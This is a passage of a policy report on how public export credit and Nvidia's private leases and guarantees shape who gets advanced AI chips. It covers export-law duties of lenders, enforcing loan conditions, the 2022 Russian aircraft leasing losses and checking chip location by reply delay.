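| Form of support | What the agency does | When the agency loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
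| Direct loan, from either | Lends to the foreign buyer or project | The borrower does not repay |
| Loan guarantee, from either | Promises to repay a private lender | The borrower defaults and the lender makes a claim |
| Export credit insurance, from EXIM | Covers the exporter or its bank | The foreign buyer does not pay |
| Political risk insurance, from DFC | Covers losses from events such as seizure or war | A covered event happens |
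| Equity, from DFC | Buys part of the project | The investment falls in value |

Suppose a foreign company orders $100 million of servers. Under an international agreement on export credit, it normally pays at least $15 million itself. A commercial bank lends the other $85 million, and EXIM guarantees the loan. If the company repays $30 million of the principal and then defaults, EXIM pays the bank the remaining $55 million, plus interest, and tries to recover the money.

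The guarantee gives the bank a reason to lend to a customer it would otherwise turn away. But because the government bears most of the risk, the bank has less reason to monitor that customer closely. If the government wants checks on who is using the servers, it has to do them itself or require them in the contract.

EXIM cannot offer almost free loans to get customers to accept its conditions, because the same international agreement sets minimum interest rates and fees. By law, EXIM must also have a reasonable assurance of repayment. Both agencies are supposed to supplement private finance, not compete with it, which steers them towards customers that banks consider too risky. Those customers are also the most likely to accept a lender's conditions, since borrowers comply only when doing so costs less than the loan saves them.

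### Looser terms for AI exports

On May 21, 2026, EXIM launched ExportAI, now called ExportSI, to finance AI exports designated by the Commerce Department (EXIM 2026). EXIM expected it to unlock "potentially billions" in financing. The initiative offers loans, guarantees and insurance for the whole range of AI products, including chips, servers and cooling equipment.

The EXIM initiative's main change is a lower requirement for American content. EXIM normally limits its medium- and long-term support to 85 percent of the contract or the value of the American content, whichever is lower. If a $100 million order of servers contained $50 million of American content, EXIM would finance up to $50 million. It can now also count some foreign content if the Commerce Department has designated the export. If $17 million of foreign parts qualified, the limit would rise to $67 million, about a third higher.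 EXIM describes a similar increase on its page about the initiative, where the limit on a larger deal rises by more than $80 million.

EXIM has also replaced detailed certificates of the content's origin with simpler statements by the exporter. These changes suit chips made in Taiwan and may well help American companies compete. They relax the conditions on the seller, and the initiative's published terms add no conditions on who may rent the chips afterwards. EXIM can still add terms to individual loan agreements.

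Under the plan, the Commerce Department would have to approve the licences for advanced AI chips before EXIM could complete a deal, according to a Reuters report carried by MEXC. EXIM could therefore refuse to finance a buyer that Commerce had approved, but it could not use a loan to get chips to a buyer that Commerce had refused. Because the licensing decision comes first, financing terms would be a much weaker way to exclude buyers than export licences.

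### How much money is available

In 2019, Congress renewed EXIM's charter through the end of 2026 and capped the bank's outstanding loans, guarantees and insurance at $135 billion. DFC's latest renewal, in December 2025, raised its ceiling to $205 billion. IFP estimates that together the two agencies have about $305 billion left to commit over six years.

Averaged over six years, that comes to about $51 billion a year, less than 8 percent of the $650 billion that IFP expected American hyperscalers to invest in AI in 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimated that one gigawatt of data centre in Abu Dhabi would cost $37.9 billion, so a year's money would pay for about 1.3 gigawatts. Loans and guarantees can stretch further because private investors pay part of the cost, but the agencies also have to fund railways, mines, power stations and many other projects. IFP notes that EXIM's leaders had signalled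 plans to put as much as all of the bank's remaining $100 billion into energy and critical minerals.

A small budget can still make a large difference in a poorer country, where a lender with a few hundred million dollars might decide whether a data centre gets built at all. Across Europe, by contrast, American companies already build and operate data centres with their own money.

DFC's plans only partly follow that logic. In December 2025 its head of investments said the agency aimed to invest in AI data centres and would focus on Latin America, along with wealthy countries such as Canada and Australia that had been outside its remit, according to Bloomberg Law's *US DFC Targets AI, Minerals in Expansion* (2025). A sound data centre project in Canada should also be able to borrow from a bank, so DFC's terms would have little influence on it.

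### Deals so far

The clearest approved deal is a small one, EXIM's August 2025 guarantee of $66 million of financing for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, reported in its *Export-Import Bank of the United States Board of Directors Approves* (2025). The bank presented that day's approvals as a way of countering China's growing influence. A country like Côte d'Ivoire has fewer sources of cheap credit than Canada, so the guarantee may well have mattered. But EXIM (2026) describes the centre as the future hub for the government's digital systems, not as a place to train or run large AI models. The deal is therefore much better evidence that EXIM can help build a data centre than that it can direct where advanced AI chips go.

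DFC has been looking for projects in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its chief executive, Ben Black, met El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, and praised the country's prospects for attracting technology investment (Carranza 2026, *CEO de financiera de EE. UU. se reúne con Bukele*). The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reports that a DFC official in that country listed data centres among the agency's priorities and said that it starts with what a government wants, then looks for private companies to do it. In the exports programme, by contrast, companies design the packages before anyone has to name a customer.

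In November 2026, Trump vowed not to let American companies build data centres abroad, a promise that was hard to reconcile with an export programme whose packages can include them. On December 4, reports emerged of projects in El Salvador and Turkey. *Trump administration begins backtracking on no data centers abroad pledge* (Knox, 2026) describes the administration as already moving to reverse the pledge. Had Trump enforced it, the ban would have affected who got chips far more than any loan condition, because it would have applied to companies that needed no loan. The two projects are too recent to show whether public support changed where any chips went.

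Counting announced projects can overstate how much is being built. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya with the backing of both governments. Despite this support, construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because there was too little demand, according to IFP.

### Would companies have made these deals anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme risks "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway" because the government leaves the choice of markets largely to the companies that apply. Those companies have an incentive to propose sales they already expect to make.

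Suppose officials support ten data-centre deals worth $1 billion each, and eight would have gone ahead without them. The government could accurately report that it supported $10 billion of exports, but it would have added only $2 billion. If chips are scarce, total sales may have risen by even less, because the two extra buyers could have taken chips that Nvidia would otherwise have sold to someone else. But that would be stronger evidence of influence over who gets chips, since public money would have put some customers ahead of others.

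The government's own figures don't resolve the objection. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits official lobbying with deals worth more than five times those won in the same period of the Biden administration. That total isn't limited to AI, and it includes the full value of any deals the companies would have won alone. IFP cites a similar figure for the US Trade and Development Agency, whose spending in 2024 reportedly generated $231 of American exports per dollar. A feasibility study can sway a buyer, but a ratio that high probably includes many sales that had other causes.

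The government's case rests more on competition with China than on those totals. In a Commerce Department statement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that promoting complete American systems would strengthen economic and national security and deepen ties with allies. EXIM's chairman, John Jovanovic, wants the next generation of innovation abroad to be built on American technology. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the programme, says in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that American standards will spread with the technology. It also wants strict and consistent security rules to stop the diversion of chips and cloud computing.

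On this view, a deal that would have happened anyway may still be worth supporting if official backing makes it happen sooner or makes it larger. Some foreign buyers may also want assurances that only a government can give. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept this in some cases, such as a foreign bank or utility worried about regulation, or a government that wants a data centre to fit its wider relationship with Washington. But they think official involvement can put off other buyers, and IFP reports that many countries want American technology without depending on the US.

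The objection is persuasive for the largest companies. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the administration planned to include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft in the programme, and none of them needs a federal loan to find foreign customers. The objection is weaker for smaller suppliers and for buyers in poorer countries, because a bank might lend to them only with a guarantee.

Winter-Levy and Tawil also recognise that, even with better administration, public money can change the result only for deals that need government help, and some of those need it because there is no sound business behind them. Officials who avoid every risky project will mostly support deals that banks would have financed, but if they seek out neglected markets they may pay for data centres that nobody uses. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggest looking for serious buyers in countries that could turn to either the US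 or China, checking that the seller can deliver, and making support conditional on customer checks and measures against smuggling. The conditions on customers and smuggling would bring the programme much closer to deciding who may use the chips.

### Evidence that public finance changed who got chips

The best evidence that export credit affects who gets advanced AI chips would come from buyers that already had any licence they needed and a supplier ready to deliver. If private lenders had refused such a buyer and an EXIM guarantee then let it buy the chips, the financing would have determined whether it got them. The evidence would be stronger if a similar buyer went without chips after EXIM turned it down. EXIM's internal files and other lenders' offers to the buyer could establish this, but both are usually confidential.

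Comparing the 33 named packages with the other applications would be less reliable because the Commerce Department presumably chose stronger consortia, which might have sold more anyway. If it had scored every proposal and set a cutoff, researchers could compare the proposals just above it with those just below. But the call rules out a fixed scoring formula, and unsuccessful consortia can revise their proposals and apply again.

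Delivery records would help with either method. IFP recommends publishing how long each data centre takes to open, how heavily customers use it, whether they renew their contracts and how much private money the federal support attracts. Researchers could use these figures to spot another stalled project like Kenya's. To work out who would have received the chips without the loan, they would also need to know the buyer's place in the supplier's queue before the loan and which orders moved back when it was approved.

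The simplest test of the conditions themselves would be a borrower that dropped a profitable Chinese customer to keep its federal loan while the export rules still allowed it to serve that customer. The November rule has made such cases harder to find, because a data centre that turns away a large Chinese developer may now be doing so to keep BIS from restricting its chip supply, whatever its loan agreement requires.

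## Private leases, loans and guarantees for AI chips

Federal lenders can commit perhaps $51 billion a year, which they have to spread over mines, railways and power stations as well as data centres. Private investors have far more money, and Nvidia wants them to spend it on chips. In August 2026 it signed memorandums of understanding with several large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion over time. Nvidia also supports customers by guaranteeing their data-centre leases, promising to rent capacity they cannot sell, and buying their shares. Finance on this scale affects who gets advanced AI chips, and so far it has mostly favoured customers who look likely to pay and those who commit to Nvidia.

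### How the $500 billion lease plan works

Pinsent Masons name Apollo Global, KKR, Brookfield, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs among the firms taking part. Their description of the plan comes down to five steps:

1. One or more of the firms set up a financing vehicle, a company whose purpose is to own chips. Insurers, pension funds and other investors fund it, largely with debt.
2. The vehicle buys chips from Nvidia and leases them to a customer.
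3. The customer's rent repays the debt, typically over three to five years.
4. Senior lenders have the first claim on the money and accept a lower return. Junior lenders earn more but take losses first.
5. If the chips fall below 25 percent of their original price, Nvidia makes up the difference.

Suppose the vehicle buys $1 billion of chips, and they are worth only $100 million when the lease ends. The guaranteed value is $250 million, so Nvidia pays

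$250 million − $100 million = $150 million

The guarantee can also lower the rent. Suppose the vehicle's owners put in $150 million and borrow $850 million at 8 percent for five years. Without a guarantee, cautious lenders would want the rent to repay the whole loan, which takes about $213 million a year. With the guarantee, they can leave the last $250 million until the end and recover it from the chips and Nvidia's guarantee. The rent needed then falls by a fifth, to $170 million a year, which some customers could afford even if they could not afford the higher rent.

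The guarantee helps much less if the customer stops paying early. After two years at the lower rent, the vehicle would still owe about $640 million.

| What happens | Debt left | Chips sell for | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer pays for all five years | $250 million | $100 million | $150 million | Nothing |
| Customer stops after two years | $640 million | $400 million | Nothing | $240 million |
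| Customer stops after two years and chip prices collapse | $640 million | $100 million | $150 million | $390 million |

In the middle case, the chips keep 40 percent of their price, so Nvidia owes nothing even though the lenders lose $240 million. The guarantee protects the lenders against the chips becoming obsolete, but they still need a customer who will pay.

The plan therefore leaves most of the choice of customers to the lenders. Nvidia told investors the capital providers would underwrite each deal independently, deciding whether the customer is a good risk. Nvidia then chooses, project by project, whether to add its guarantee. If it guaranteed a quarter of the full $500 billion, it could owe up to $125 billion, but it has promised only "limited" support for parts of some projects.

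### Lenders' doubts in autumn 2026

The return for everyone in the plan depends on how long a chip keeps its value. According to Pinsent Masons, lenders have assumed that chips lose value quickly and have wanted their money back within three to five years. Nvidia replies that customers still use its A100, a six-year-old chip, and that rents for newer chips have risen. Both facts come from a period of exceptional demand. Old chips could lose much of their value if developers learned to get the same results with far less computing, or if too many data centres opened at once.

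Reuters reported on October 1 that banks and investors valued the chips less than Nvidia did. A lower valuation reduces how much buyers can borrow against the chips. If a lender cuts its loans from 70 percent of the chips' cost to 60 percent, the buyer has to find $400 million for every $1 billion of chips, instead of $300 million. A hyperscaler could pay that from cash, but a neocloud would probably have to sell shares or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate.

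Selling shares and borrowing both became harder for neoclouds that month. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three of the best-known neoclouds, fell by 15 to 20 percent in a week, and that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent. Parekh adds that Nvidia's investments help neoclouds pay for the part of a project that lenders will not fund. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, reports that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud, after Firmus failed to list its shares.

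Some borrowers could still get very large sums in 2026. Lenders backed the $43 billion SpaceX lease described earlier, but SpaceX had promised to keep paying whatever happened to the chips, so the lenders may have trusted the company more than the hardware. Nvidia has also given more guarantees since the summer, raising their maximum value by $9.5 billion in a quarter to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's Ohio campus accounts for $105 billion of both this total and the earlier $108.5 billion, so the guarantees for everyone else rose from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. The $500 billion is much less certain, because Nvidia warned in August that its memorandums might not lead to final agreements.

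### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

The largest guarantee supports a data centre project in Pike County. SB Energy, a developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, will build, own and operate the data centres and lease them to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) also promised to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

Nvidia will owe money under the guarantee only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways on its rent or power payments. The guarantee grows as each of nine phases opens, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year (which begins in early 2028), and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* calls the arrangement a residual value guaranty. It differs from the 25 percent promise in the lease plan, which depends on the resale price of chips. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes'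 *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

Nvidia has a good commercial reason to require, with limited exceptions, that the campus use its hardware. *The Guarantor of Last Resort* (Sridharan and Raghavendra M.) cites Nvidia's estimate that each generation of hardware on the site could bring in $150–200 billion. Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after the cost of making its products, so one generation could earn it $112–150 billion, more than the maximum cost of the guarantee. This comparison makes the deal look somewhat better than it is, because if OpenAI were in enough trouble to default, it would probably not be paying for new chips either.

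The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. This suggests that SB Energy and its lenders wanted more security than OpenAI could offer alone, and that Nvidia's influence over OpenAI depends partly on OpenAI's weak credit. It is unclear from Nvidia's summary of the terms whether the hardware condition would end at the same time. OpenAI had also agreed in October 2025 to use up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, so it has not committed to a single supplier everywhere.

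Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News. Other financiers therefore have to accept the project too, though they may do so only because they expect the guarantee.

### Minimum payments for neoclouds

For smaller cloud companies that want to borrow to buy chips, the main obstacle is often the lack of a well-known customer. Patrizio (2026) writes in *Nvidia's Next Move?* that banks have traditionally wanted such loans to be backed by a long contract with a hyperscaler. CoreWeave could offer a contract with Meta, but a smaller company that hopes to serve a hundred start-ups has no such contract to offer.

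Nvidia began filling that gap in the quarter to July 2026 by promising to rent capacity from neoclouds that buy its equipment, usually for six years. A neocloud can take the capacity back at any time and sell it to customers who will pay more. If certain criteria are met, Nvidia gets a share of what those customers pay. By July 26, these promises totalled $36 billion.

Suppose a neocloud owes its lender $55 million a year, and Nvidia guarantees it $60 million in revenue in return for 20 percent of anything above that. If other customers rent only $40 million of capacity, Nvidia pays $20 million and the lender still gets its money. If they rent $90 million, Nvidia collects

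20% × ($90 million − $60 million) = $6 million

Patrizio notes that most large clusters depend on five-year commitments, which few start-ups can make. A neocloud with guaranteed revenue can instead accept contracts of one to three years from its customers. Chen (2026) points out in *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* that the arrangement also benefits Nvidia by reducing its dependence on hyperscalers.

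Nvidia has also committed $20 billion to data-centre leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies. Sites with enough power are scarce, so the leases let Nvidia choose who gets data-centre space as well as who buys its chips.

These commitments account for most of the $170 billion-plus figure that circulated widely in October. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the chipmaker as "something of a central bank" for companies beyond the tech giants. Parekh breaks the total down into $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, plus more than $7 billion of direct investment. The $164.5 billion consists of the $108.5 billion of guarantees and $56 billion for minimum payments and sites. But $105 billion of it, about three-fifths of the full total, supports the campus of OpenAI, which is an AI developer rather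 than a neocloud. The support that clearly goes to neoclouds is about $46 billion, much less than the headline figure.

### Which customers needed the support

Nvidia's guarantees change who gets chips only if some customers would otherwise have bought fewer or none. Nvidia has a strong incentive to think that neoclouds and AI developers lack the credit to grow without its support, because this justifies its spending. But the way banks lend supports the claim for neoclouds without a long contract from a hyperscaler. These companies probably could not have borrowed enough for a large cluster at a rate they could afford.

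The case is weaker for a neocloud that has a contract with a creditworthy customer. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan relied on Meta's promise to pay. Without Nvidia's help, CoreWeave might have bought fewer chips for customers with weaker credit, but it could still have bought the chips for Meta.

Hyperscalers clearly didn't need the support, but it is harder to judge whether OpenAI did. Without it, OpenAI could perhaps have leased a smaller campus, paid more or found another guarantor. The first building will not open until 2028, so there is nothing to compare yet.

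Sales figures do not establish whether Nvidia's financing has increased sales to customers other than hyperscalers. Data-centre revenue from these customers grew by 25 percent in the quarter to July, against 13 percent for hyperscalers. Tunguz (2026) argues that Nvidia is funding these other buyers, partly by letting customers pay later, and notes that the average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days. But Nvidia has given longer payment terms to customers with strong credit, who could probably have bought anyway. The minimum payments began only that quarter, too late to explain much of the growth.

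Nvidia may cut back its guarantees, which would provide a better test of their effect. Kress reportedly resisted some of the deals under Jensen Huang and cut the Ohio guarantee from a proposed $250 billion. In November she told analysts that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help, according to Technopolis News. Sridharan and Raghavendra M. predict that neoclouds would be unable to refinance their debts if she stopped giving guarantees. If she did stop, and neoclouds' orders fell while hyperscalers' orders did not, that would be much stronger evidence that the guarantees had determined who got chips. Nvidia's total sales might hardly change, because with chips still scarce it could sell those from cancelled orders to other buyers.

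### Credit, loyalty and public policy

Private financiers can choose between customers on three quite different grounds.

| Ground | Who benefits | Who loses out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | Companies with cash or a rich customer | Start-ups with neither | CoreWeave's loan backed by Meta's contract |
| Loyalty to a supplier | Customers who commit to one company's chips | Those who want to mix suppliers | Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio |
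| Public policy | Users the government accepts | Users it wants to exclude | A loan that forbids breaches of export rules |

The first two can work against the third. A lender judging only credit might welcome a neocloud whose main customer is Tencent, because a long contract with a large, profitable Chinese company is good security. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal for computing in Japan is the kind of contract that banks want to see. Loyalty to Nvidia doesn't exclude Chinese developers either, since many of them would gladly use only Nvidia chips.

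In most private deals, the only term tied to public policy is a general promise to obey the law. Commercial loans commonly require the borrower to comply with sanctions and export rules. If the borrower breaches that requirement, the lender can demand repayment or waive the breach, and it often waives if the borrower is paying on time. Nvidia has not described any condition in its guarantees about who may use the computing power.

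Nvidia may become more careful. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board has created a committee on national security and export controls. A company that earns a share of a neocloud's revenue also has good reason to examine the neocloud's customer records, so Nvidia may be better placed than most banks to check who is using the chips.

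Nvidia's guarantees widen the range of customers but could give lenders less reason to look into them. A lender whose loan depends on Meta's contract has to know that Meta is the user. If the loan depends instead on a minimum payment from Nvidia, the lender can be repaid without knowing anything about the start-ups renting the machines.

### What export law already asks of financiers

The Export Administration Regulations already apply to people who finance a shipment. General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from financing, selling, storing, transporting or servicing an item covered by the regulations while knowing that a violation connected with it has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. "Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as in the November 2026 rule.

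General Prohibition Ten is less demanding than US sanctions law. A lender that has seen nothing suspicious is not liable under it. Under sanctions law, a bank can face a civil penalty for paying a sanctioned person even if it did not know who the person was, so banks check payments against sanctions lists automatically.

In guidance issued in October 2024, BIS advised lenders and other financial institutions to check customers against its lists of restricted parties at the start of the relationship and regularly afterwards. It also advised them to look into warning signs, such as a customer who refuses to say who will use the goods. BIS did not generally expect banks to screen every payment for export violations as it happened, but it recommended real-time screening for certain names, including companies that have lost their export privileges.

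The guidance is advice, but a bank that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it did not know. BIS wrote it largely with shipments to Russia in mind, nearly two years before Nvidia's lease plan. In May 2025 BIS applied General Prohibition Ten to AI chips more directly. It warned that anyone who dealt in Huawei's Ascend chips, including by financing them, risked breaking the prohibition because Huawei had probably developed or made them in violation of US rules.

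The November 2026 rule seems to increase financiers' legal risk. For years, a lender could know that a Malaysian data centre was renting chips to a Chinese developer and be fairly confident that nobody was breaking export law. Rentals above the rule's threshold now need a licence. A lender that learns a required licence is missing and still advances more money for the chips appears to risk violating General Prohibition Ten itself.

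Because the prohibition covers sales and transfers, a secured lender that knows a borrower has diverted the chips securing its loan may also need permission from BIS before it can repossess and resell them. In principle, civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $2 billion on a $1 billion deal. Lenders therefore have good commercial reasons to care about export violations if they think someone will discover them.

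### How the government could ask for more

When BIS licenses chips for a leasing vehicle, it could start by naming the permitted customer, requiring regular reports on who is using the chips and insisting on approving any later lease. A lessor would find these terms hard to refuse because it could not get the chips without the licence. But the terms would apply only where the export needs a licence, which leaves out data centres in the United States and many in Europe.

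The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators already examine how well banks comply with sanctions, and they could examine loans for AI chips in a similar way. With authority from Congress, they could also make banks ask about Chinese users of data centres in the US, such as the ones where ByteDance rents Nvidia chips. Such a rule could reach further than an export licence. But a rule for banks alone would not cover investment firms such as Apollo, KKR, Brookfield and BlackRock, and it would push more of the business towards investment firms that already want it.

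The government can also make checks on users a condition of its own guarantees, and Congress could require private guarantors to do the same. A company like Nvidia could then refuse to cover a neocloud that did not know its customers. Part of the Ohio campus is on federal land, so the government may also be able to require these checks as a condition of using the land, unless it has already agreed to terms that rule this out.

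The US government already restricts, for public policy reasons, whom Americans may finance. Since January 2025, Treasury Department rules have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, and required them to report others. The rules mainly cover shares and similar stakes. They generally don't cover ordinary secured loans or chip leases, so the government would have to extend them considerably to control who gets computing power.

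Any new checks would cost small borrowers more relative to the size of their loans. If examining users costs $500,000 a year for each data centre, that adds 0.05 percentage points to the annual cost of a $1 billion loan and 2.5 points to that of a $20 million loan. The smaller neocloud might lose its financing because of the cost of the checks, even if all its customers are acceptable. Regulators could exempt small clusters, as BIS does with its threshold for remote access, but a restricted user could then spread its rentals over several of them.

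The effect on competition is a harder problem. If Nvidia had to screen the users of every project it supports, it would have another reason to turn customers away, and regulators in several countries are already asking how it allocates supply. A neocloud that also bought AMD's chips might never know whether Nvidia had refused it for security reasons or for buying from a competitor. Published criteria and an outside examiner would help, though neither would force Nvidia to give anyone a guarantee.

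Financiers could also object that closer checks would give them the knowledge that makes them liable. A lender that inspects a data centre and finds something ambiguous may be in a worse legal position than one that never visited. BIS could reduce that risk by promising not to penalise lenders that carry out agreed checks and report what they find. Without such a promise, lenders may check only enough to show that they did not deliberately avoid learning of problems.

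Borrowers can avoid checks by using a foreign bank that doesn't require them. If compliance costs a borrower $3 million a year on a $1 billion loan, the foreign bank's loan is cheaper as long as its interest rate is less than 0.3 percentage points higher. The incentive to switch is stronger if the checks would make the borrower lose a profitable customer. The US could ask allies to adopt similar rules, but it would need the agreement of every country with a bank large enough to take the business. Checks that Nvidia had to demand before delivery would be much harder to avoid than checks by American lenders alone, because a foreign bank cannot supply Nvidia's chips.

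## Enforcing a condition after the chips are delivered

A borrower's promise is worth little unless the lender can detect and punish a breach. In the earlier example, keeping a promise would have cost a company $150 million, while breaking it carried a one-in-ten chance of losing $500 million. The company would do better to keep the promise only if the chance of that loss rose above

$150 million ÷ $500 million = 30%

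A government that has licensed a shipment has much the same problem as a lender, because it can no longer stop those chips by refusing a licence. It can still refuse the next shipment, which a lender usually cannot do. Both need to know where the chips are and who is using them.

### What a lender can write into the contract

A promise not to serve forbidden users needs supporting promises. The borrower might agree to keep the chips at a named address, ask before moving or subletting them, send a list of serial numbers every quarter, and let the lender's engineers into the data centre. Equipment lenders commonly ask for terms like these so that they can find the collateral. A list of large customers and their ultimate parent companies would be a bigger request, since many cloud contracts are confidential.

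If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender usually has to give it time to fix the breach, often about 30 days. After that, the lender can declare a default, demand full repayment and try to repossess the chips. American commercial law lets a secured lender repossess equipment without going to court if it does so peacefully. The lender may also disable the equipment without removing it. But data centres have guards and locked halls, so in practice the lender would need the operator's help or a court order. If the borrower files for bankruptcy, the lender generally needs the court's permission before it can act against the chips.

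These steps are slow compared with the work they are meant to stop. Suppose a neocloud takes on a forbidden user just after sending its quarterly report. The lender finds out 90 days later, spends 30 days investigating and gives 30 days' notice, which makes 150 days in all. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on its 2,048 H800s, so the training took roughly

2,800,000 ÷ (2,048 × 24) ≈ 57 days

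A user with a similar cluster could train two such models and get more than halfway through a third before the lender could seize any of the machines.

A penalty can also be too large to be a believable threat. A lender that calls in an $8.5 billion loan over one small customer may bankrupt the borrower and lose money itself, and the borrower knows this. A higher interest rate after a breach would be more believable because the lender gains by imposing it. Two extra percentage points on a $1 billion loan would cost the borrower $20 million a year.

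### Who answers for compliance when the chips move on

Under US export rules, whoever makes an export or transfer is responsible for it, even if someone else owns the goods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they knew that it planned to divert the chips. A foreign reseller is itself liable, and BIS can impose civil penalties on it without a foreign government's help, but an arrest usually depends on extradition.

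A lessor has more continuing responsibility than a seller, because it makes the next transfer itself when the lease ends.

| What happens | Who makes the transfer | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First delivery | The exporter | Whether a licence is needed, and whether it covers the operator, site and use |
| The operator rents computing to a large Chinese customer | The operator | Whether the rental exceeds the November rule's threshold |
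| The operator passes the chips to another company | The operator | The new company's owners, location and use |
| The lessor leases the chips to a second customer | The lessor | Whether the first licence covers that customer |
| A lender sells the chips after a default | The lender or its agent | The buyer, and whether anyone has already broken the rules |

The law firm Pinsent Masons identifies end-user certificates as one difficulty. These are signed statements of who will use the goods and for what, so the first customer's certificate does not show the second customer's plans. The firm also advises companies to consider what happens in a default or insolvency when the lessor is a special financing vehicle rather than an established technology business. Such a vehicle may have no compliance staff, so it would have to hire someone to keep the records and check the next user.

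A licence requirement can also make repossession less attractive. Suppose a lender seizes chips in Malaysia worth $400 million, and chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. Waiting six months for permission to deliver them to a new buyer would cost

$400 million × (1 − 0.7^0.5) ≈ $65 million

A lender facing that loss may prefer to leave the chips with a borrower that has broken the export terms but is still paying.

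### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

Aircraft lessors learned in 2022 that legal title to equipment can be worth little when the equipment is in an unfriendly country. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, Russian airlines were leasing about 500 aircraft from foreign companies. European Union sanctions gave lessors until March 28 to end the leases.

The lessors had a strong legal position. They owned the aircraft, most of which were registered outside Russia, and Russia had joined the Cape Town Convention, a treaty that helps owners recover aircraft after a default. But on March 10 a Russian government order restricting aircraft exports took effect, and four days later a new law let airlines register the foreign aircraft in Russia. Lessors mainly recovered aircraft that were already abroad. Russia's transport minister said the country lost 78 aircraft this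 way, which left more than 400 in Russia.

AerCap, the largest aircraft lessor, had 135 aircraft and 14 engines with Russian airlines. It recovered 22 of the aircraft and three of the engines, and took a charge of about $2.7 billion.

The lessors had more success recovering money. AerCap collected about $1.3 billion in 2023 through settlements over the Russian airlines' insurance, including $645 million for 17 aircraft and five engines that Aeroflot had leased. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled that the war-risk insurers of AerCap and other lessors had to pay because the Russian government's order had caused the loss. AerCap won about $1.035 billion, less than it had sought under its broader cover. Other insurers settled, and Air Lease, an American lessor, reported more than $600 million from settlements in the first half of 2025.

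The insurance money compensated the lessors slowly and only in part. It did nothing for a government that wanted to deny Russia the use of the aircraft, because Russian airlines kept flying them. A residual value guarantee or an insurance policy on diverted chips would likewise repay the lender without taking any computing power away from the user.

Most chip lessors would have a better chance of recovering their property than the aircraft lessors did in Russia, where the government openly helped airlines keep the planes. If a customer breaks a lease in Japan or Malaysia, the lessor can expect local courts to hear the case, and both governments want to keep receiving American chips. The Russian case is a better guide to what might happen in a country whose government wants the user to keep the chips.

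### Why chips are harder to recover than aircraft

AI chips are harder to keep track of than airliners, which have registration marks and need runways. Eight H100s fit in a server that two or three people can lift into a van. Nvidia's newest systems are somewhat easier to track because a rack with 72 chips weighs more than a tonne and needs liquid cooling, but a thief can still take a rack apart.

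Delay also costs an owner of chips far more than an owner of aircraft. The London judgment came 39 months after the aircraft were lost. Over that period, a $100 million aircraft losing 4 percent of its value a year would fall to $88 million, while $100 million of chips losing 30 percent a year would fall to $31 million. A lessor that then won the chips back would have little of value left to lease.

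Nvidia could refuse to supply software updates, technical support and spare parts for diverted chips. The chips would become less useful over time, especially for new kinds of models, but the software already installed would keep working. A shortage of spare chips wouldn't stop a cluster quickly either. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a cluster of 2,000 would lose about nine chips a year. Russian airlines needed parts much more urgently, and many of their foreign aircraft kept flying on parts stripped from other planes or bought through third countries.

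### Finding a chip from the delay in its reply

Chips have one advantage over most leased equipment, which is that they can help prove where they are. A recent Nvidia data-centre chip contains a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. To check its location:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
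3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the message has to go there and back,

greatest distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip could be in China or nearby on a congested network.

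An operator can easily make a chip seem farther away than it is by adding delay. Making it seem closer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a private fibre line could do this. It works if the inspector estimated distance from ordinary internet delays, which are lengthened by indirect routes, but not if the inspector used the maximum possible signal speed. To allow for microwave links, which are faster than fibre, a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum and treat a 5-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 750 kilometres.

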